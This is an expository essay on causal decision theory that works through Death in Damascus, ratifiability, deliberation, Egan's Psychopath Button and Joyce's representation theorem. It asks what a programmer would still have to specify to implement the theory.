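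The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or travel to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and must go there. If they are in the same city tomorrow, the man dies. Suppose Death is a perfect predictor, the man knows all this, and surviving is worth 1 to him and dying 0.

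Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Because he is certain that Death predicted correctly, p is also his credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo. His journey has no influence on where Death is, so a causal program leaves this credence at p when it supposes either act. The values are:

- Aleppo: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p
- Damascus: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If p is below 0.5, the man should go to Aleppo, and if p is above 0.5, he should stay in Damascus. The more he expects to choose a city, the worse that choice looks. Fusco (2023) calls this "decision dependence". Stalnaker's, Lewis's and Joyce's formulas all give the same two values here, but none includes a rule for setting p.

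### Can a deliberating agent have such a credence?

Isaac Levi thought that p doesn't exist. He held that an agent can't have a credence about whether it will perform an act that it regards as open to choice. One of his reasons depends on treating a credence as a willingness to bet at certain odds. If someone offered the man a large bet that he will go to Aleppo, he could win it by going. The bet would give him a new reason to go, so the odds he accepted wouldn't show how likely he had thought the journey was before the offer.

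Joyce replied in 2002 that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such credences. Similarly, a thermometer that heated the water it was measuring wouldn't show that the water had no temperature. He also argued that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts. Lewis's formula as written doesn't require this, because its weights are credences in dependency hypotheses, not in acts.

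In Death in Damascus, however, the man can't have a credence about where Death is without having one about where he himself will go, because he is certain that they will be in the same city. A program that followed Levi would have neither credence, so it couldn't calculate the expected utility of going to either city. It could still handle Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but in Death in Damascus the better choice depends on where Death is.

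Joyce later went further in slides for a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. He says that an agent must take account of what it is likely to do whenever this bears on what its acts would cause, as in Death in Damascus.

### Four conventions

If the agent does have a credence in its own acts, the programmer has to decide how to use it. The four programs below all call the function value(act, p), which returns 1 − p for Aleppo and p for Damascus.

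The simplest convention is to use whatever credence the agent has at the start, p0:

```
use_initial(p0):
    return the acts with the highest value(act, p0)
```

If p0 is 0.1, the program returns Aleppo, which has a value of 0.9 against 0.1 for Damascus. If p0 is 0.9, it returns Damascus. The program always returns an answer, but the answer depends on a prediction the agent may have made before thinking about the problem.

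Another convention is to require a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best once the agent assumes it is going to do it:

```
ratifiable():
    for each act a:
        p = 1 if a is Aleppo, otherwise 0
        keep a if no act b has value(b, p) > value(a, p)
    return the acts kept
```

Here the program returns an empty list. If the man assumes he will go to Aleppo, Death is there too, so Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 1. If he assumes he will stay in Damascus, the values are reversed.

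Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, traces the idea of ratifiability to the second edition of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey was an evidential decision theorist, and Skyrms says that he had originally designed the book's system to do without causal concepts. But according to Schwarz, adding ratifiability to causal decision theory was a popular response in the early 1980s to cases in which choosing an act reveals that another would have been better. Harper accepted that the theory makes no recommendation when no act is ratifiable, because he considered such cases pathological. A program would still have to select an act in those cases, which include Death in Damascus.

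The same program can also return too many answers. In a variant of the case, a generous friend takes Death's place. He is also a perfect predictor, and he leaves $10 in Aleppo if he expects the man to go there, or $5 in Damascus if he expects him to stay. Both acts are ratifiable, even though one pays twice as much as the other, so the program needs another rule to choose between them.

A more elaborate convention lets the agent change its mind. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains the reasoning with a version in which the man values his life at $1,000 and has to pay $1 to reach Aleppo. Suppose he is 90% confident that he will stay. Then staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But if he thinks of himself as someone who does what is best, noticing this should make him more confident that he will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. His original credences didn't include this information,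 so *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes him as revising them and evaluating the acts again, until further evaluation changes nothing:

```
deliberate(p0, revise):
    p = p0
    repeat:
        new_p = revise(p)
        if new_p = p, return p
        p = new_p
```

Skyrms developed this model of deliberation. The function called revise has to raise the agent's credence in acts that are worth more than the status quo and lower its credence in acts that are worth less. The status quo is the average value of the acts, weighted by the agent's current credences that it will do them. One rule that Joyce gives as an example multiplies each act's credence by its value, then divides by the value of the status quo. In the original problem, the status quo is worth p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p), so the man's new credence in Aleppo is

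p × (1 − p) / 2p(1 − p) = 0.5

He gets there in one step from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Both cities are then worth 0.5, so he has no reason to revise further. The program returns the number 0.5 rather than an act.

The last convention ranks acts by how far they fall short of being ratifiable:

```
graded():
    for each act a:
        p = 1 if a is Aleppo, otherwise 0
        score(a) = value(a, p) − value(the other act, p)
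    return the acts with the highest score
```

In Death in Damascus both acts score −1, so the program returns both. David Barnett calls this score an act's degree of ratifiability. Pruss (2025) proposed an equivalent rule on his blog, then found that Barnett had proposed it first. Pruss gives an example in which neither of two acts is ratifiable but one still seems better. Box A contains $60 if a predictor expected the agent to take B, and $10 otherwise. Box B contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take A, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is perfect, A scores $10 − $50 = −$40 and B scores $0 − $60 = −$60, so the program takes A. Pruss argues that A seems better because the agent should be indifferent if A instead contained $50 or nothing, and the actual A contains $10 more in either case.

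Gallow defends a theory of this kind in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020). He distinguishes two sorts of good news: an act can reveal that the world is good in ways the agent doesn't control, or that the act can make the world better. An agent who one-boxes gets the first sort, since the box is probably full, but two-boxing would still have paid $1,000 more. The score excludes the first sort because it compares both acts under the same assumption about what the agent will do. The paper links to a computer notebook that applies the theory to other decisions, so code already exists for at least one convention.

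A $1 fare is enough to separate the conventions further. The table uses a starting credence of 0.1 in Aleppo for both versions of the problem:

| Convention | Free journey | $1 fare to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credences | Aleppo | Aleppo |
| Ratifiable act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deliberation | Credence 0.5 in each city | Credence 0.5005 in Damascus, 0.4995 in Aleppo |
| Degree of ratifiability | Either city | Damascus |

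With the fare included, going to Aleppo scores −$1 − $1,000 = −$1,001, while staying scores $0 − $999 = −$999. The man is certain to die in either city, so saving the dollar seems sensible.

Spencer argues in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (2023) that ranking acts by degree of ratifiability can't be right in general, because it conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option it knows to be the best. The conflict could arise if Death is right 99% of the time and the man is almost certain that he will stay in Damascus. If he can know things without being certain of them, he may know that Death is in Damascus, and so that Aleppo is the better choice. But Aleppo scores −$981, below Damascus at −$979, so the program rules it out.

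### Starting points and revision rules

Deliberation needs more input than the other conventions. It requires a starting credence and a rule for revising it, and the formula for causal expected utility provides neither. In the problem with the generous friend, the man is indifferent between the cities when his credence in Aleppo is 1/3. Joyce's example rule takes him towards certainty that he will go to Aleppo and collect $10 if he starts above 1/3, and towards certainty that he will go to Damascus and collect $5 if he starts below it.

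The choice of rule can matter even when there is only one place to settle. Joyce states his example rule for positive utilities, but Death in Damascus includes a utility of 0. If the man starts out certain that he will stay, the rule divides zero by zero. Adding 1 to every utility avoids this and ordinarily makes no difference to a decision, but here a man who starts at p = 0.1 then moves only to about 0.16 in the first step. A man who starts at 0 stays certain of Damascus, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0, even though his program assigns Aleppo a utility of 2 and Damascus a utility of 1.

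Another rule sets the credence in each act equal to the act's current value. This satisfies the requirement to favour acts that are worth more than the status quo, and a small change in p always produces a small change in the result. But if the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo starts at 0.1, Aleppo is worth 0.9, so his credence moves to 0.9. Aleppo is then worth 0.1, so his credence moves back to 0.1, and the program never stops.

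Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to argue that a settled state exists whenever there are finitely many acts and states and the revision rule is continuous. The theorem doesn't guarantee that deliberation will reach one, as the last example shows. But Arntzenius regards the step-by-step process as an aid to understanding the settled state, and thinks an ideally rational agent would be in such a state all along. A program could therefore search for settled states directly, with no starting credence. If there are several, Arntzenius says the agent should be in one with the highest utility. For the generous friend, that means being certain of going to Aleppo.

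This removes the dependence on p0, but it is a new rule, and a causal decision theorist might question it because the friend has already left the money. If the man is in fact confident that he will stay, and therefore that the money is in Damascus, preferring to be in the Aleppo state looks like preferring good news about what the friend did.

### The Psychopath Button

Philosophers could treat cases like Death in Damascus as curiosities because the two acts were nearly symmetrical and nobody had strong feelings about which to choose. That became harder in 2007, when Andy Egan published several cases in which one act seems clearly wrong. In the best known, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Most people who hear the story think he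 shouldn't press it.

Arntzenius supplies numbers for a version of the case. Pressing the button is worth −100 if the agent is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, while leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. It would be 0.9 if he learned that he was going to press, and 0 if he learned that he wasn't. The four conventions now have four different results:

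| Convention | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credences | Pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9 | Press |
| Ratifiable act | Pressing is worth −89 if he assumes he will press, and 10 if he assumes he won't | Nothing |
| Deliberation | Pressing is worth 0 when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 | Credence of about 0.10 in pressing |
| Degree of ratifiability | Pressing scores −89 and not pressing scores −10 | Don't press |

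Arntzenius prints slightly different figures for the value of pressing after the decision and for the settled credences, but these are the ones that follow from his inputs.

Egan thought the case refuted causal decision theory. Fusco reports that Egan thought the theory's motto was to do what has the best expected outcome, holding fixed one's initial views about the causal structure of the world. On that reading, the theory uses the agent's initial credences, so Paul should press.

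Joyce denies that the theory ever said this. He accepts that an agent's current credences determine how it should evaluate its acts at that moment, but not that it should act on that evaluation immediately. It should first take account of all available evidence about what its acts would cause, and it should be able to believe that it will do what it judges best. Paul's initial evaluation meets neither condition. He rates pressing highly only because he thinks he is unlikely to press, and once he notices that he favours pressing, he has new evidence that he is a psychopath.

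According to Joyce, causal decision theorists have always assumed these conditions implicitly. That may be a good answer to Egan, but it implies that the published formulas are incomplete, since a programmer who implemented Lewis's equation exactly as written would have Paul press the button.

Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection depends on what counts as an option, and that it fails if an agent chooses between intentions instead of outward acts such as pressing a button. This could protect the theory, but the programmer would also have to decide whether the agent's options are intentions or outward acts before listing them.

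### What the settled state permits

Arntzenius and Joyce agree that a rational agent should reach a settled state, but they disagree about what the agent may do next. In Paul's case, deliberation ends with a credence of about 0.10 that he will press the button, and he must still either press it or not.

Arntzenius calls this state a mixed decision, after the mixed strategies of game theory, in which a player chooses among acts at random with fixed probabilities. For Arntzenius, though, a mixed decision is the set of credences that the agent has about its acts once it has finished deliberating. He doesn't think Paul should use a random device, because people rarely have one that controls their acts, and adding one would change the problem by making each setting of the device a further option. On his view, decision theory prescribes credences about the acts and doesn't evaluate the acts themselves,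 which he admits is odd. A program that implemented this theory would output a credence, and some other component would have to determine whether to press the button.

Joyce allows the agent to perform any act that still has a positive credence in the settled state, because all such acts have the same expected utility. The settled credences measure how strongly the agent's motives incline it towards each act, and they don't oblige it to randomise. A program based on Joyce's view would therefore return both acts in Death in Damascus, and also in Paul's case, where many people think pressing is plainly wrong. In the version with the fare, it would sometimes pay $1 to send the man to a city where he is certain to die, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes as an odd result.

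Joyce also explains why randomising wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose Paul could use a device that presses the button with probability 0.1, and that using it gave no evidence about whether he is a psychopath. His credence that he is one would stay at 0.01, so pressing outright would still be worth 8.9, while using the device would be worth 0.1 × 8.9 = 0.89. So the mixture isn't ratifiable either. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's answer depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal instead.

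The disagreement affects how much the revision rule matters. Joyce shows this with another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, in which the agent has a gun aimed at the tyrannical King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. Of the people in the agent's position, 30% have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Those with the lesion shoot 70% of the time, and those without it 10%. At the start, shooting is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with 12.5% of those who refrain, so neither act is ratifiable.

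As the agent becomes more or less confident that it will shoot, it has to adjust its other credences. Joyce considers two ways of doing this:

- In free updating, the agent keeps its credence in the lesion given each act. It settles when its credence in shooting is 0.60.
- In constrained updating, the agent keeps its credence in each act given the lesion or its absence. It settles when its credence in shooting is 0.40.

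In both settled states, the agent has credence 0.5 in the lesion, and shooting and refraining are both worth 0. But the agent leans towards shooting under one rule and towards refraining under the other. Joyce suggests that free updating suits an agent who thinks the lesion doesn't constrain its choice, while constrained updating suits one who thinks the lesion partly causes its choice. He prefers constrained updating but says he has no principled argument against free updating.

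On Joyce's view of what the settled state permits, both programs return the same list, "shoot" and "refrain". On Arntzenius's view, one program returns 0.60 and the other 0.40, and only one of these can be the credence that rationality requires. Arntzenius considers free updating the natural rule but doesn't make it part of his theory.

The fourth convention doesn't reliably match Egan's intuitions either. Egan thinks the agent should refrain, but with Joyce's numbers shooting scores −5 and refraining −7.5, so a program that ranks acts by degree of ratifiability would shoot.

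### Conditioning on the act first

A program that assumes the agent does an act, updates on this, and then calculates the act's causal value is evidential. Fusco develops a proof of this that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. The method might seem simpler, and in Paul's case it gives the answer most people want, since pressing is worth −89 and not pressing is worth 0.

The proof assumes two principles about counterfactuals. Conditional excluded middle is the principle that, for any act A and state S, either "if A, then S" or "if A, then not S" is true. Modus ponens is the principle that if A and "if A, then S" are both true, then S is true.

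Consider only the worlds in which the agent does A. If "if A, then S" is true in one of them, S is true there by modus ponens. Conversely, suppose S is true in one of these worlds. "If A, then not S" can't be true there, because modus ponens would make S false. So by conditional excluded middle, "if A, then S" is true. Among the worlds where the agent does A, then, the counterfactual and S are true in exactly the same ones. It follows that

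P((A □→ S) & A) = P(S & A)

and dividing both sides by P(A) gives

P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A)

The left-hand side is the probability of the counterfactual after the agent conditions on the act, and the right-hand side is the probability an evidential decision theorist would use. If each state has the same weight in both formulas, each act has the same value under both.

The result holds even if we reject conditional excluded middle. The proof only requires that "if A, then S" and S agree in worlds where the agent does A. Fusco notes that this is guaranteed by strong centring, the assumption that every world is closer to itself than any other world is. The result also holds for imaging, because once the program has conditioned on A, all the credence is in worlds where the agent does A, and a centred imaging function leaves it there.

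Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's counterfactuals about chance. Given that the agent does A, its credence that A would produce certain chances equals its credence that those chances actually obtain. Averaging over the possible chances then gives P(S | A) again, as long as the agent's credences match the chances it expects.

Ratifiability also has the agent assume that it will do an act, but it doesn't collapse in this way. Newcomb's problem shows why:

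| | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent assumes it will one-box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| If the agent assumes it will two-box | $100,000 | $101,000 |

A program that conditions on each act before evaluating it compares the $900,000 in the first row with the $101,000 in the second, so it one-boxes. A program that looks for ratifiable acts compares the two values within each row, where two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, so it two-boxes. Whether a program gives causal or evidential advice can therefore depend on which cells it compares, even when it has calculated every cell with the same causal formula.

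The result is awkward for Egan. He thinks two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem, but he also wanted agents to anticipate what their acts would teach them about causes. If they do this by using P(A □→ S | A), they will one-box. Fusco thinks the result is awkward for causal decision theorists too, because an agent should normally defer to what it will believe once it is better informed.

She prefers to answer the proof by denying that agents learn counterfactuals about chance by conditioning. She compares them with statements about what might be true. An agent who learns that it might rain should give rain some credence above 0, but conditioning can't raise a credence that starts at 0. If counterfactuals about chance also directly constrain an agent's credences, the proof no longer applies. A programmer would then need a different learning rule for these counterfactuals.

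### The Adversarial Offer

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer designed a case in which an agent's beliefs about its own choice cost it money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

At least one box must contain $3, because the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both. The buyer's credences that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a program that uses the buyer's initial credences buys a box whatever those credences are. But the box the buyer takes contains $3 only 25% of the time, so buyers lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

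The other conventions depend on how the seller makes mistakes, so suppose she is equally likely to make either wrong prediction. If the buyer assumes it will take the first box, that box is worth −$0.25 and the second is worth 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625. If it assumes it will take neither, each box is worth $1.625. No act is ratifiable, so a program that requires a ratifiable act returns nothing.

Deliberation settles when the buyer has credence 0.5 in taking each box and 0 in taking neither. At that point each box is worth about $0.69. A program based on Joyce's view would therefore allow the buyer to take either box but not to walk away, and the buyer would still lose 25 cents on average.

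Joyce can defend this with his general answer to complaints about regret, which is that when no act is ratifiable, an agent can expect to regret its choice without having chosen irrationally. Here the buyer would also regret refusing, because it would then be 87.5% confident, for each box, that the box contains money. This defends the buyer's rationality but doesn't change what the program does.

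Ranking the acts by degree of ratifiability can change the buyer's choice. The pseudocode for that convention compares each act with "the other act", but this case has three acts. One programmer might compare each act with its best alternative. Taking a box then scores −$0.25 − $1.625 = −$1.875, refusing scores −$1.625, and the buyer walks away. Another programmer might compare each act with the average of its alternatives. Refusing still scores −$1.625, but taking a box scores about −$1.06 because the average includes the $0 from refusing, so the buyer takes a box.

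## Does Joyce's formalisation close the gaps?

A programmer can follow the imaging formula and still keep the predictor's accuracy fixed, in which case her program one-boxes. An obvious place to look for a rule against this is James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), a book-length formal treatment of the theory.

Joyce wrote the book to give causal decision theory an adequate representation theorem, rather than to close these gaps. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility in the theory's sense. Joyce thinks a decision theory needs one before we can take it seriously, and Ethan Bolker had already proved one for evidential decision theory. He thinks causal decision theory gives the right answers in Newcomb's problem and similar cases, but he calls it "something of a mess"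 because nobody had proved an adequate theorem for it.

### Two ways to suppose an act

Joyce evaluates each act under the supposition that the agent does it. In his chapter *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, he distinguishes two kinds of supposition. When an agent supposes a proposition *indicatively*, she provisionally adds it to what she knows and keeps its evidential connections, so she never has to revise anything she is certain of. When she supposes it *subjunctively*, she imagines it being true in a situation that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

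Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we suppose indicatively that she takes the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If we suppose it subjunctively, she just ends up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

Joyce opens his book with a joke version of Newcomb's problem. A "patsy gene" makes people both interested in decision theory and bad at choosing. Everyone who turns to page 3 has the gene, and everyone who stops before then lacks it. Turning the page doesn't give anyone the gene, and the rest of the book is fun to read. Joyce puts the odds at 50 to 1 that the reader isn't a carrier. If the fun is worth 1 and having the gene −100, the two kinds of supposition give these values:

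| Act | Probability of the gene, indicative | Value | Probability of the gene, subjunctive | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the page | 1 | −99 | 1/51 | −0.96 |
| Stop reading | 0 | 0 | 1/51 | −1.96 |

Joyce puts both calculations into one formula. He writes P(Y‖A) for the probability the agent gives to Y when she supposes that she does A, and u(O[A, S]) for the utility of the outcome of doing A in state S. The value of a proposition X on the supposition that she does A is then

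V(X‖A) = Σ [P(S & X‖A) / P(X‖A)] × u(O[A, S])

where the sum runs over the states. This is how good the news that X is true would be, once she has supposed A. On the supposition that she one-boxes, for instance, the news that the opaque box is full is worth $1,000,000.

The agent chooses between acts A and B by comparing V(A‖A) with V(B‖B). Supposing that she does A makes A certain, so V(A‖A) equals Σ P(S‖A) × u(O[A, S]). This is the evidential formula if P(S‖A) is a conditional probability, and the causal formula if it is a causal probability. Joyce concludes that "all value is a kind of news value" and that the two theories disagree only about how to suppose an act.

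The formula allows many kinds of supposition besides these two. *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell 2023) defines a supposition rule as any function s that takes a credence function p and a proposition R and returns a credence function s(p, R) that gives no credence to worlds where R is false. Conditioning and imaging both fit this definition, but so does a wishful rule that makes you certain the opaque box is full whichever act you suppose.

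### What the theorem proves

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the book's seventh chapter, Joyce takes both probability and preference under a supposition as primitive. The agent judges, on the supposition that she does a given act, which propositions are more likely and which would be better news.

The formula already dictates several conditions that her judgments have to meet. Write X‖A ≻ Y‖B if she prefers X on the supposition of A to Y on the supposition of B. No agent fits the formula unless the following hold:

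- **Ordering.** Her preferences are transitive. If X‖A ≻ Y‖B and Y‖B ≻ Z‖C, then X‖A ≻ Z‖C.
- **Averaging.** If X and Y are incompatible, both have some probability under A, and X‖A ≻ Y‖A, then X‖A ≻ (X or Y)‖A ≻ Y‖A. News that leaves open which of two things happened is worse than the better one and better than the worse one.
- **Additive likelihood.** If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then X is at least as likely as Y under A exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z" under A.
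- **Certainty.** P(A‖A) = 1.

A representation theorem works in the other direction. It starts with an agent whose judgments obey the axioms and proves that some probabilities and utilities fit both the formula and her judgments.

Joyce also wanted the probabilities to be unique, because he thought Bolker's theorem didn't constrain an agent's beliefs enough. Bolker's axioms concern only preferences, and two quite different sets of credences can fit the same preferences. For example, these two agents rank the same propositions in the same order:

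| | Credence in rain | Credence in dry weather | Utility of rain | Utility of dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −2 | 2/3 |

Both prefer dry weather to no news and no news to rain, and both give no news a value of 0. The same method works for a much richer set of propositions. If V gives no news a value of 0, we can replace P(X) with P(X) × (1 + cV(X)) and V(X) with V(X) / (1 + cV(X)). The ranking stays the same for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(X) positive. In the weather example, c is 0.5.

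Joyce avoids this by using judgments of likelihood as well as preferences. If the agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, only the first row fits. The zero and unit of the utility scale are still arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect which act is best.

### Armendt's theorem

Armendt had already proved a representation theorem for Skyrms's version of causal decision theory in 1986, by reinterpreting a theorem that Peter Fishburn published in 1973. The agent in Armendt's theorem ranks propositions, and lotteries between propositions, under various hypotheses. For example, she might want to go swimming less under the hypothesis that it rains this afternoon, while the hypothesis that it is snowing in Tibet makes no difference to how much she wants to swim.

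Armendt writes x,A for x under the hypothesis A. Of his eleven axioms, three are especially important:

- **Mixing.** If the agent is indifferent between x,A and z,B, and between y,A and w,B, she is also indifferent between (½x + ½y),A and (½z + ½w),B. Here ½x + ½y is a lottery that gives x and y equal odds.
- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and x,A is at least as good as x,B, then x,(A or B) is no better than x,A and no worse than x,B. A swim on a holiday that may be sunny or cloudy ranks between a swim on a sunny one and a swim on a cloudy one.
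- **Variety.** For any incompatible A and B, there is some x that she prefers under A and some y that she prefers under B.

The variety axiom helps put utilities under different hypotheses on a single scale. Armendt's axioms together guarantee a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. The two are related by

U(x, A or B) = P(A | A or B) × U(x, A) + P(B | A or B) × U(x, B)

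Armendt uses these conditional preferences to test whether a programmer has divided up the states correctly. The main condition is that, for each state K, the agent is indifferent between A,K and A,(A & K). That is, once she has assumed K, also assuming that she does A must not change how much she wants to do A.

Newcomb's problem shows how the test works. Under the hypothesis that the box is full, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. Adding the assumption that the agent two-boxes doesn't change that value, so this hypothesis passes. Under the hypothesis that the prediction is right, the agent is equally likely to be a one-boxer with a full box or a two-boxer with an empty one. Two-boxing would pay $1,001,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, so it is worth $501,000. Adding the assumption that she two-boxes lowers that value to $1,000, so the hypothesis that the prediction is right fails.

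These values assume that two-boxing wouldn't change what is in the box. If an agent instead holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, she values two-boxing at $1,000 under the hypothesis that the prediction is right, whether or not she also assumes that she two-boxes. "Right" and "wrong" therefore pass the test for her, and Skyrms's formula then favours one-boxing. Armendt's test reveals the causal beliefs behind an agent's preferences without correcting them.

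Joyce considers none of the earlier theorems fully acceptable. His own covers both causal and evidential decision theory. Theorems in Bolker's style need no lotteries, whereas Armendt's requires an agent to rank lotteries with every possible set of odds, which he admits is unrealistic. He suggests treating the axioms as conditions on a larger ranking that a real agent's preferences should fit into.

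This weakens the uniqueness result for a robot with few preferences. Suppose a robot would pay 40 cents but not 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads, and has no other preferences about the coin. Any credence in heads between 0.4 and 0.6 fits these preferences, so two programmers could extend the robot's ranking in different ways and give it different credences.

### Can the theorem choose a supposition rule?

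Joyce wanted a common foundation for causal and evidential decision theory, so his theorem supports both and can't be used to choose between them. It also doesn't exclude some theories that Joyce rejects. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the constraints on suppositional probabilities as a "free parameter" in the theorem, and they use the theorem for functional decision theory, in which an agent supposes that its decision procedure has a certain output. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor has modelled that procedure, supposing a different output also changes the prediction, so the agent one-boxes.

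The programmer who keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed can use the theorem too. Her agent ranks acts by Joyce's formula, so its rankings satisfy every condition the formula imposes.

A formal test that does separate imaging from conditioning is whether supposition respects averages. Take an agent who thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty. If she learned that it was full, she would be 90% confident that she will one-box, and if she learned that it was empty, 10% confident. Supposing that she one-boxes, she can find the probability that the box is full in two ways. She can suppose the act separately in each case and average the results, or apply the supposition to her present credences:

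| Supposition rule | If she learned "full" | If she learned "empty" | Average | From her present credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Imaging, contents fixed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imaging, accuracy fixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Imaging always passes this test because it moves each world's credence separately. In a related result, Blackwell proves that we can express a theory's recommendations as ordinary expected values under the agent's present credences, for every utility function, only if the theory's supposition rule is a form of imaging. The main causal theories meet this condition, and Jeffrey's evidential theory in general does not. But the accuracy function also meets it, and Blackwell thinks functional decision theory probably does too.

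Joyce's theorem also runs in the wrong direction for a program. It starts with the agent's preferences, whereas a program has to start with probabilities and utilities and end with an act. V(A‖A) and V(B‖B) are on the same scale only if the agent's preferences include a comparison between A on the supposition of A and B on the supposition of B. But that comparison is the choice the program has to make, so a programmer who had it would already know the answer.

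Joyce could fairly reply that the theorem is meant to justify the theory. It shows that the theory's notion of expected utility makes sense and applies to a wide range of decisions. It could also help a programmer building an assistant for a particular client. The programmer could ask the client to compare some simple prospects, work out the client's probabilities under each supposition, and use them in decisions too complicated for the client to judge directly. Two programmers who got the same full set of answers would recover the same probabilities. But a client who keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed under each supposition would get an assistant that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

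### Bounds on causal probability

Joyce's causal theory includes more than the theorem. Gallow points out that Joyce prefers to read causal probabilities subjunctively, so that each one reflects how likely the agent thinks something would be if she did the act. This reading rules out plain conditioning, but it still allows the accuracy function, because someone can sincerely believe that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it.

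Joyce's bounds on causal probability, which depend on the chances the agent expects, are also part of his theory. If Chᴬ(C) is the chance that C would have if the agent did A, the bounds are

Σ x × P(Chᴬ(C) = x) ≤ Pᴬ(C) ≤ 1 − Σ x × P(Chᴬ(not C) = x)

The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by g, the agent's credence that there is no fact about what the chance would be. In the remaining cases, the chances of C and not-C add up to 1, so the two sums add up to 1 − g.

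In Newcomb's problem, g should be 0. The chance that the box would be full if the agent one-boxed is 1 if the box is full now and 0 if it is empty. Both bounds are then 0.5, so they rule out the accuracy function's 0.9. If a clerk instead fills the box after hearing the choice, both bounds are 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, which is correct.

So the bounds do what the theorem can't, as long as the agent has the right beliefs about Chᴬ. But Chᴬ is defined by a counterfactual. The programmer who keeps accuracy fixed will say that in the worlds where the agent two-boxes and the box is empty, the box would certainly have been full if the agent had one-boxed. She therefore calculates the expected chance of a full box by adding 0.45 from the worlds where the agent one-boxes and the box is full to 0.45 from the worlds where it two-boxes and the box is empty. Both bounds are then 0.9,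 and her program satisfies them exactly.

### What the programmer still has to supply

Joyce's theory deals with the gaps in the standard formulas to different degrees:

| Choice | What the 1999 theory does | What the programmer still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide up the states | Closes the gap | Nothing |
| Which imaging function to use | Narrows the gap | Beliefs about counterfactual chances, and a value between the bounds |
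| When to use the evidence | Narrows the gap | A rule for foreknowledge |
| The agent's credence in its own acts | Takes it as an input | A starting credence, and a rule for revising it if she wants one |

Joyce's general formula lets an agent update on her evidence either before or after supposing that she performs an act A. She updates first if she uses V(A‖A) with a P that already includes everything she has learned. If P is her prior and E is her evidence, using V(E‖A) means supposing A first and then updating on E. Joyce's rule for choosing uses V(A‖A), so updating comes first as long as P represents her current beliefs.

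Foreknowledge remains a problem for Joyce's formalisation. When the trusted seer foretells heads, Joyce's bounds, read literally, set the causal probability of heads at 0.5. The agent therefore turns down the winning bet, just as she does under imaging by chance. The bounds also conflict with centring in this case. If she has any credence that she will bet, a centred imaging function leaves that credence in worlds where the coin lands heads, which raises the causal probability of heads above 0.5 unless something else lowers it. Joyce could restrict the bounds to agents without foreknowledge, but then the program would need another rule for agents who have it.

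The agent's credence in its own acts is part of P, and the formula has no rule for setting it. Joyce later required an agent to consider what its own inclinations reveal before it acts, but the formula doesn't include this requirement.

### Are causal beliefs an input like any other?

A defender can argue that none of this makes the theory imprecise, because it takes causal beliefs as an input, just as it takes credences, and specifies how to use both.

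In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont show that if preferences between interventions obey certain axioms, we can identify the causal judgments behind them, much as we can recover credences from preferences.

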